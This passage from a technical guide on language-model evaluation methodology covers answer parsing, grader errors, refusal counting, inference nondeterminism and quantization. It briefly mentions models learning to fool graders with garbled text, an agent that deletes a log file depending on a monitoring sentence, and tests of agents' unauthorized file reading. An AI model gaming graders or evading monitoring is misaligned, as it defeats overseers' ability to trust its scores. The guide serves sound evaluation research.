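Even when an API returns log probabilities, they may not match how often it gives each answer. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) counts answers instead if the API rescales the probabilities over the tokens it displays, or if it samples by a rule that the reported probabilities don't reflect. A researcher can test for this by sampling 200 short replies to one item. If the API reports 33 percent for "Yes" and that figure is accurate, about 95 percent of such samples will contain between 53 and 79 yes replies.

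## Extracting and grading answers

A harness that scores written replies has to find the answer in each one and decide whether it is right. A strict pattern accepts only one exact wording, while a loose pattern looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply. A symbolic mathematics checker turns the model's answer into an expression and compares its value with the reference answer's. Researchers can also give the reply to a grader.

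These methods make different errors. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2. The strict pattern accepts only the exact reply "Answer: 1/2", the loose pattern accepts any reply containing "1/2", and the symbolic checker evaluates the last mathematical expression in the reply. The grader has the reference answer and applies a slightly lenient standard.

| Reply | Correct? | Strict | Loose | Symbolic | Grader |
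|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: 1/2" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The probability is 1/2." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Answer: 0.5" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Answer: one half" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Answer: 1/3. Many people would say 1/2." | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Either 1/2 or 1/3, depending on the assumptions." | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The loose pattern and the symbolic checker both mark four replies as correct, which is the right total. But the loose pattern mislabels four of the six replies and the checker mislabels two, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the labels are right.

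Symbolic checkers also disagree with each other. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the answer was a list of ten numbers, and the model put five in one box and five in another. A strict checker and the Math-Verify library rejected the reply, while OpenAI's o3 and another version of Math-Verify accepted it. *TinyV* (2025) lists smaller differences that can make a checker reject a correct answer, such as ∞ in place of +∞. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can also alter a reference answer while reading it, unless the researcher first puts it in the box notation that models use.

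### A false effect from unequal errors

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of items correctly, whether or not the prompt asks it to explain its answer. Responses with explanations end in more varied ways, so the parser misses 10 percent of their correct answers, compared with 2 percent for responses without explanations. The measured scores are 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 percent and 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4 percent. Asking for explanations seems to lower accuracy by 6.4 points, although it has no effect. With about 710 items in each condition, this difference has an 80 percent chance of being statistically significant in a standard test.

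Parsers often have different error rates for different models, because their errors depend on how a model writes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based mathematics checkers against GPT-4o's labels. Over 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and 22 percent on one hard dataset. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers were more complicated. Using such a checker to compare a strong model with a weak one would therefore understate the gap between them.

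One remedy is to run the rules first and send only the answers they reject to a grader. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers that were accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and over 98 percent of the accepted answers were still correct.

### Two tests on a public leaderboard

Hugging Face's leaderboard, the source of the conflicting MMLU scores in 2023, also had problems with grading mathematics answers. Its test used 1,324 difficult problems, and each reply had to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The harness then had to find the answer, convert it to a symbolic expression and compare it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at every step.

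| Step | Model's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | Found no answer |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read the equation as 0 |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, where the reference is 1/3 | Treated the two as different |

Hugging Face then re-evaluated all 3,751 models with Math-Verify. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put the answer in a box, which the old program couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

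The prompt included five worked examples with the required ending, so the old score measured both mathematical ability and the ability to imitate a format. The model with the highest score was not the best at mathematics.

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* article on the reading test DROP reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. One cause was the program that standardized numbers. It turned the reference answer "10" into "10.0" but left the model's "10" unchanged if a line break followed, so the two didn't match.

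The other cause was a rule that ended generation at the first full stop. A model about to write 12.25 stopped at "12", so no model ever got a decimal answer right. Good models imitated the worked examples closely, so after the answer they started a new line and invented the next passage. The extra words also lowered their scores.

Cutting the saved replies at the first line break fixed the second problem, and the scores then agreed well with those on other tests. It could not restore the missing decimals, because the models had never generated them. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard.

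### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The researchers sent the models' replies to 50 easy programming problems directly to an online judge, which ran and tested the code. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52 to 10 percent, and many people read the paper as proof that the model had gotten worse.

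The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. The judge tried to run the marks as part of the program. The revised paper gives the results, in percent, with and without the extra text.

| Version | Reply as written | Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4, June | 10 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2 | 48 |

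GPT-4's 42-point fall becomes an 18-point rise. With 50 problems, that rise is just under two standard errors if the two sets of replies are treated as independent, so the evidence against the 42-point fall is stronger than the evidence for an improvement.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon after the original paper, objected that the paper had checked whether the code ran but not whether it was correct. It also distinguished a model's capability from its behavior, which developers change often through fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues still count the added marks as a fault, because the prompt asked for "the code only" and the marks would break any software that ran the output directly. That is a fair complaint about GPT-4 as a software component, but it isn't evidence of how well the model programs.

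The critique also challenged a test that asked models whether numbers were prime. Every number in the original test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the later model seemed to have become much worse. On 500 composite numbers, the June version did better, and the critique concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task.

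When Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critique excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including numbers ending in 0 or 5, which the March version could recognize as composite.

Format also affected other results in the paper. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its nominal answer was wrong even when it went on to conclude that the number was prime. In a test of questions that required several searches, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent between March and June, partly because the agent software could not parse the March version's replies, even when they contained the correct answer. GPT-4's success at answering "yes or no" in square brackets fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent,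 apparently because the June version capitalized the word inside the brackets.

### Graders with and without a reference answer

A model used as a grader can handle an answer written as "one half" or put in a box, but without a reference answer it also has to solve the problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on hard mathematics problems in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion weights scored 0.97 with the reference answer, higher than the much larger DeepSeek V3 without it.

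The pattern was similar when people graded replies to questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the strong graders had no reference answer, more than 80 percent of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. These errors inflate scores, while a strict parser's errors lower them, so switching from a strict parser to such a grader can look like a large improvement in the model.

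Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they change the task. A classifier that saw only the answer options, without the question, got 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would get 10 percent. When models had to write their own answers, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20 percent, and the ranking of models changed on both tests.

Comparison with a reference answer works only if the question has one correct answer and is clear without its options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they did not meet this requirement. They also did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague or multiple answers, like the last reply in the 1/2 example. Huang and colleagues found that graders that write out their reasoning are easy to fool, even with empty characters or garbled text. This weakness matters most when a model is trained against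 the grader, because the model can learn such tricks.

Graders can also record an answer that a reply doesn't contain. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of extracting multiple-choice answers with human readings of the same replies. How well the extracted answers matched the human readings depended on the prompt format, and even extractors built on language models assigned options to replies that contained no valid choice.

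Published scores also depend on the grader. Epoch AI notes that the choice can change scores considerably on tests such as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

### Counting refusals

Many safety studies count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared this method and a fine-tuned grader with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The counts were calculated from the study's published error rates.

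| Method | Refusals counted | Refusals missed | Compliant replies counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 94 | — | — |
| Keywords | 57 | 41 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned grader | 100 | 7 | 13 |

The refusal rate was 47 percent by human count, 28.5 percent by keyword matching and 50 percent by the grader. The keyword list mostly missed indirect refusals, so it made the models look more dangerous than they were.

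Keyword matching does much better on some replies than on others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. For keywords it was 0.54 in this study, 0.37 in *SORRY-Bench* (2024) and 0.80 in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). The last figure covers only replies on which the human annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones. Trained graders' scores varied less, at 0.80, 0.84 and 0.93. But *SORRY-Bench* also tested two general-purpose safety classifiers, which did about as badly as keywords. A method that worked in one paper therefore needs to be checked again on another paper's replies.

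*XSTest* (2023) shows a false effect in real data. Llama 2 and Mistral each received 200 unsafe prompts, with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. The table gives the percentage of responses that were full or partial refusals.

| Model | Human | Keywords | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 100 | 95.5 | 73 |
| Mistral, safety prompt | 96.5 | 67 | 68.5 |
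| Mistral, no system prompt | 36 | 7.5 | 27.5 |

By human count, the safety prompt made no difference to Llama 2's overall refusal rate, but GPT-4's labels show an effect of 12 points, about three standard errors. For Mistral, keyword matching put the refusal rates with and without the prompt almost 30 points too low, but it got the difference between them nearly right, at 59.5 points compared with 60.5 by human count. GPT-4's labels were closer to the human ones for both rates, but they gave a difference of only 41 points because their errors were less equal.

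Keyword matching can also misclassify sympathy as refusal. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" and then helped, but keyword matching counted the reply as a refusal. GPT-4 was also an imperfect grader, since it refused to classify 11 very harmful replies from Mistral. The paper counted these as compliance. Dropping them would have removed some of the worst replies from the data.

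A researcher who can't relabel everything can still test whether a finding holds without the doubtful labels. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to detect refusals on survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. On sensitive questions, the answer probabilities at the moment of refusal matched human survey results better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690, where 1 is perfect). Some of the detected refusals might have been real answers, but removing the rows that a human-validated check had flagged widened the gap slightly, from 0.028 to 0.030, so mislabelled refusals do not seem to explain it.

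### Verdicts that change between runs

The grader is also a language model with inference settings, which experimenters often forget to set. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program calls its grader without a temperature or seed, so the provider uses its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the boundary between pass and fail received different grades across identical runs, with disagreement as high as about 50 percent over 20 runs.

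Setting the temperature to 0 made flips less common but did not stop them. Even when Tamba restricted sampling to the single most likely token, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still flipped. Some newer models have no temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as graders can't reduce flips this way.

Seven items chosen for being borderline are weak evidence of how often verdicts flip in a whole evaluation. If the grader passes or fails 20 of 1,000 items at random with equal probability, this adds only 0.2 percentage points to the standard deviation of the average score. The randomness matters more when a decision depends on a few items. If a release rule depends on the verdict for one of those 20, the release has an even chance of being approved or blocked.

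Other studies find that temperature affects single verdicts more than averages. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites work in which graders repeated their verdicts over 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. In a test on 30 replies, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. The correlation between the average scores and the true levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88.

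Repeated grading therefore reduces noise, but it does not correct a grader that is consistently too strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that the average severity of 11 graders hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.7, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A second grader is a better check than a second run, although two graders can share an error. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed on 91.7 percent of refusal labels, but that figure does not show how often both were wrong.

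### Correcting for known errors

Let p be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

The same formula can correct refusal rates. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, keyword matching caught 56.4 percent of refusals and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of compliant replies. If it flagged 20 percent of a new set of similar replies as refusals, the corrected refusal rate would be (0.20 − 0.038) / (0.564 − 0.038), or 31 percent.

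A researcher has to estimate s and f separately for each condition. In the earlier example, f is zero and s is 0.90 in one condition and 0.98 in the other, so dividing 72 and 78.4 percent by s gives 80 percent in both. A researcher who pooled the conditions and used the average s of 0.94 would get 76.6 and 83.4 percent. The false effect would grow from 6.4 to 6.8 points and would look more trustworthy because the scores had been corrected.

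Hand-checking is slow, so it makes sense to focus on the replies where the errors are. With 1,000 items per condition, the parser rejects 280 replies in the first condition and 216 in the second. Labelling 100 rejected replies from each would turn up about 29 correct answers in the first and 7 in the second. Scaling these up and adding the accepted replies gives 80 percent correct in both conditions. The labelling leaves an uncertainty of about plus or minus 2 points on the difference, compared with about plus or minus 4 if a random sample of 250 replies per condition were used only to estimate s. Labelling rejected replies also takes less work, but some accepted replies still need checking to confirm that f is close to zero.

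Rare behavior needs particular care, because a high rate of agreement can hide a useless grader. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent runs break a rule, and the grader misses all 10 and wrongly flags 5 others. It agrees with the human labels 98.5 percent of the time. Kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_e is 98.51 percent, so kappa is about −0.01. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on unauthorized file reading but about zero on two other kinds of violation. The paper attributes such low values mainly to violations being rare, so that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. That may be right, but a grader that never catches a violation would also have a kappa near zero. Reporting s and f separately distinguishes the two cases.

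The following procedure catches most parser and grader errors before they reach a paper.

1. Save every full reply, and give unparsed outputs their own category, separate from wrong answers, refusals and truncated replies. Report the size of each category by condition.
2. Score the saved replies with a second method and read the cases where the two disagree.
3. Draw a random sample of accepted, rejected and unparsed replies from each condition. Hide the condition and the automatic label from the people who check them.
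4. Have two people label part of the sample. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the annotators agreed on 90.5 percent of replies, so even the human standard has errors.
5. Estimate both error rates for each condition, correct each score, and include the uncertainty from hand-checking in the confidence interval. If s is close to f, the scorer carries almost no information and needs replacing.
6. Fix the grader's model version, prompt and settings, then run it twice on the same replies. Report the share of verdicts that change next to the score, as Tamba recommends.

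## Why repeated runs differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same prompt often produces different replies, as Larsen's refusal experiment showed. The variation starts with rounding, and server traffic can determine how numbers are rounded.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which resemble scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The fewer bits a format has for the digits, the larger the gaps between the numbers it can represent.

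| Format | Total bits | Bits for the digits | Gap just above 1 | Gap just above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

BF16 is the usual choice for running models, because it covers the same range as FP32 in half the memory.

Each addition rounds its result to the nearest number the format can represent, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total in this example, but order can change the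 total of other sums.

A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in every layer. Programs called kernels do this on the graphics processor (GPU), and many kernels add in an order that depends on the amount of work. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the GPU has only one row to add, it has processing units to spare, so one unit computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the kernel adds the two results. If there are four rows, each unit can add whole rows from left to right. With a = 1, b = 0.001, c = 0.0016 and d = 0.0027 in BF16, the first order gives 1.0078 and the second gives 1.

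Real kernels usually keep their running totals in FP32, so the differences are smaller than this. But they round the results to BF16 between operations, and any difference that remains after rounding passes through all the later layers.

### From server load to a different reply

Inference engines process many requests together in a batch because this is much faster than processing them one at a time. New requests can join the batch and finished ones can leave after each token, so the batch size changes with traffic. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, so a request's logits can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

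These differences are usually too small to change which token is most likely, but they can change it when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of the same question split. At that point, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. In the first run, the probabilities differ by a factor of 1.133, which corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125. That is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so a single step in one logit could explain the switch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) recorded such a step directly in *BlockLock*. 280 tokens into a reply, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two tokens.

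Once one token differs between two runs, the model is continuing a different text in each. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

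Long replies have more chances to diverge. If one token in 5,000 changes between runs, 2 percent of 100-token replies contain a change, compared with 86 percent of 10,000-token replies. Reasoning models are therefore much more likely to diverge than models that answer immediately.

Horace He gave this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab. In the post's test, a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

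Using a dedicated machine doesn't remove the variation, because a harness usually sends many items at once and their replies finish at different times, so the batch size still changes. The engine may also reuse stored computations when a prompt starts with text it has already processed. This can change how the attention kernel groups its sums, so the second run of a prompt may differ from the first even if no other request is running.

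### The older explanation

Before He's post, the usual explanation was that GPU threads run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order of addition changes from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, with thousands of parallel threads, and got the same bits every time. The computation that turns a prompt into logits typically contains no atomic adds. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same replies. A user sees variation because other users' requests change from run to run.

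The older explanation still holds for some kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results when the GPU model, software, quantization format and number of GPUs sharing the model were fixed, and traced an exception to certain kernels for quantized weights. Qi and colleagues found that on an H100 GPU, one of the default attention kernels produced two or three different replies to the same prompt even when the GPU was handling no other requests. Switching off that kernel made every run identical. Anyone who wants exact repetition should first test a single request on an idle machine, because batch-invariant kernels can't make runs identical if another operation varies on its own.

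### How much benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 settings, which combined two GPU types, GPU counts of two and four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in each number format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
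|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models. On AIME'24, the length of their replies to the same question also varied in BF16, with a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, over 90 percent of the first model's replies diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

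The 9-point figure comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, independent draws would produce a standard deviation of 9.1 points. A standard deviation estimated from 12 values is also uncertain by about a fifth. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the spread is close to 1 point. I think these results show that rounding can change a reasoning model's answers almost as much as sampling does. They don't show that one GPU or batch size makes the model better at mathematics.

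More recent results are similar. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems on a standard SGLang server at three levels of load.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed final answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Average accuracy barely changed, since nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A researcher studying single items would still see 33 unexplained flips from one model. A changed token can also change what an agent does. In a study by Qi and colleagues, changing the lengths of the other requests in the batch led to a different function call for 2 of 188 queries.

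### Batching and refusals

If a request is close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, other people's traffic could in principle determine whether the model helps. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested this with greedy decoding. The first experiment ran three small models, of 1 to 3 billion weights, at different batch sizes. Labels changed 0.51 percent of the time on safety items and 0.14 percent on capability items, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

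Most of that effect came from the automatic scorer. When Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips, only 17 were genuine changes in behavior. In most of the others, the model had behaved the same way in different words, such as by rephrasing a refusal, and the scorer had labelled the new wording differently. After correction, about 0.16 percent of items changed. This figure is approximate because one person did all the reading.

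In a larger experiment with 15 models, labels on safety items changed about as often overall as labels on capability items (0.94 times the rate). The rate for safety items ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. These counts rely on automatic pattern matching, and the first experiment showed that a scorer can create many false label changes. Models whose text changed more often also had more label changes (a correlation of 0.91), partly because a label is unlikely to change unless the text does.

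Kadadekar also tested the cause by rerunning 55 candidate flips from the first experiment on the vLLM engine. With standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels. Batch-dependent arithmetic therefore caused the flips on that machine.

Another test varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect but could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips that had a direction, 28 were toward unsafe replies, so a larger test would be worthwhile. The engine's records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22 percent of cases. For now, the evidence suggests that batching adds a little noise to refusal rates. An unexplained difference of several points between two experiments probably has another cause.

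### Making runs repeat exactly

The simplest fix is to compute in FP32, which makes flips rare but roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues wrote a version that stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and with it at most 3.4 percent of replies diverged.

Batch-invariant kernels use one order of addition for every batch size. When the batch is small, the GPU then can't split a long sum across its idle units, so it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang engine adopted Thinking Machines' kernels, and vLLM has a similar mode. The engine must also stop choosing kernels by batch size. The SGLang and vLLM modes do this by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps several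 fast kernels, fixes the values that determine the choice between them, and tunes those values in advance for the expected traffic.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. For attention, one kernel runs when the GPU is full and another handles the remaining work, and both add numbers in the same order. The report also describes removing atomic adds from the part of training that computes weight updates, where the older explanation of run-to-run variation does apply.

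Other systems keep the standard kernels and control their inputs. LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the recomputed token. It checks only the requests that need exact repetition. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, such as 256. BlockLock keeps the number of requests per group constant and pads their prompts to standard widths, so that a protected request always occupies the same position in a group of the same shape.

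Splitting a model across GPUs can also change its replies. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer and computes part of each sum, so using four GPUs instead of two changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, arrange the additions in a fixed binary tree that is the same for every number of GPUs they tested. Across 12 settings, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 7.9 different replies to each AIME'24 problem with batch-invariant kernels alone, and one reply per problem with the fixed tree added.

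| Method | Reported cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short replies | Slow down every request |
| Detent | 4 to 17 percent more time per token | Needs suitable kernels, and new tuning if the traffic changes |
| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second instead of 931, with one protected request in 11 | Cost grows with the share of protected requests |
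| CoRun | 15 to 324 percent more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Wasteful when few requests are running |
| BlockLock | 5 to 7 percent more time than standard vLLM, in groups of four | Repeats only at a fixed batch size |
| Fixed-tree addition | 22 to 63 percent more time than ordinary BF16 | Uses slower multiplication kernels |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | "Minimal", without an overall figure | Written for that model's design |

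SGLang's deterministic mode added 10 to 33 percent to running time in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Xin and colleagues measured 1.6 to 6.3 times the normal time per token, in tests that included heavily loaded servers. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, hardware and loads differ. Nearly all the methods also require the same GPU type, software version and number format in both runs. A researcher who calls a closed model through an API can't install any of these methods.

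### Reinforcement learning with two engines

Reinforcement learning usually relies on one engine to write replies quickly and another to update the weights. The standard update is

θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a)]

where θ is the weights, μ is the step size, R(a) is the reward for reply a, and π_train(a) is the probability that the training engine gives that reply. The formula assumes that the replies came from π_train. They actually came from the sampling engine, whose kernels round differently, so the model learns from replies drawn from a slightly different distribution. The retokenization errors described earlier cause a mismatch of the same kind.

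Small differences can add up over a long reply. If the training engine gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.1 percent higher than the sampling engine does, it gives the whole reply 2.7 times the probability. If the differences go randomly in both directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical discrepancy for the whole reply is about 3 percent. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because a rounding difference can change which parts are used.

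In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch between the training and sampling engines. Training went smoothly when the two engines matched bit for bit, and also when they didn't match but each reply's contribution was multiplied by π_train(a) / π_sample(a), the ratio of the two engines' probabilities.

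Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and reached 60 percent accuracy with ordinary kernels, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels and 73 percent with exactly matching engines. Xin and colleagues used a training recipe known to collapse in BF16. With standard kernels, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500, while with matching engines it reached 0.84. Because they chose a recipe known to fail, this result shows that rounding can ruin a training run but not how often it does.

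Safety researchers also use reinforcement learning, for example to test whether a certain reward leads a model to cheat. If a run collapses or two seeds produce very different models, a quick first check is to compare the log probabilities that the sampling and training engines compute for the same tokens.

### When to repeat exactly and when to sample more

Exact repetition is most useful for questions about one particular output. A developer who has rewritten part of a harness can run the old and new versions on the same items, and any changed token points to a changed input. A researcher who finds one alarming reply in 10,000 can reproduce it and inspect the model's activations. An outside auditor with the same hardware can check that a published transcript came from the stated model.

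Determinism doesn't make an estimated rate more accurate. Running 100 items twice on a deterministic engine gives the same 100 replies, so the second run adds no information about how the model usually behaves. In Thinking Machines' speed test, the batch-invariant kernels took 1.6 times as long as the standard ones. Using that extra time to generate more replies per item would make the part of the standard error that comes from sampling about a fifth smaller.

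Researchers can also sample varied replies at temperature 1 and reproduce each one exactly later. To do this, the engine needs batch-invariant arithmetic and a random seed tied to each request, so that other requests can't change which random numbers it uses. This needs testing on the actual mix of requests. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded replies repeated when every request used temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

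A single pair of runs can't isolate the effect of a prompt change, even on a perfectly deterministic engine. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in one run but leaves it alone in a second run, where a sentence about monitoring has been removed from the prompt. Removing any sentence changes the logits slightly, which could have flipped a near tie between two tokens early in the run and changed what the agent did later. Repeating both runs exactly would reproduce the difference without explaining it. The researcher needs many samples with and without the sentence, and ideally a third condition that removes an unrelated sentence of similar length.

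To measure the variation in an experiment, a researcher can run 100 items one at a time at temperature 0, then again in parallel at the load planned for the experiment. Comparing the two runs shows how often the replies' wording changes and how often those changes alter the label. Someone should read every changed label before attributing it to the model, since nearly three quarters of the candidate changes in Kadadekar's study were scoring errors. With a closed model, the researcher can't control the load, but can repeat the same 100 items at different times of day.

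## Running a quantized model

The weights of an open model usually come as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to about 35 gigabytes. The resulting errors are the same in every run, unlike the rounding errors in the previous section, which varied with server load. A quantized copy is therefore a slightly different model, and repeating the experiment does not average the difference away.

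### Rounding a row of weights

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, sets a step size Δ from the largest weight w in the row and stores every weight as a whole number of steps:

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Here N is the number of bits. For a row with the values −0.80, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

| Weight | Steps at 4 bits | Value at 4 bits | Error at 4 bits | Value at 8 bits |
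|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.3125 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.11875 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.0375 |

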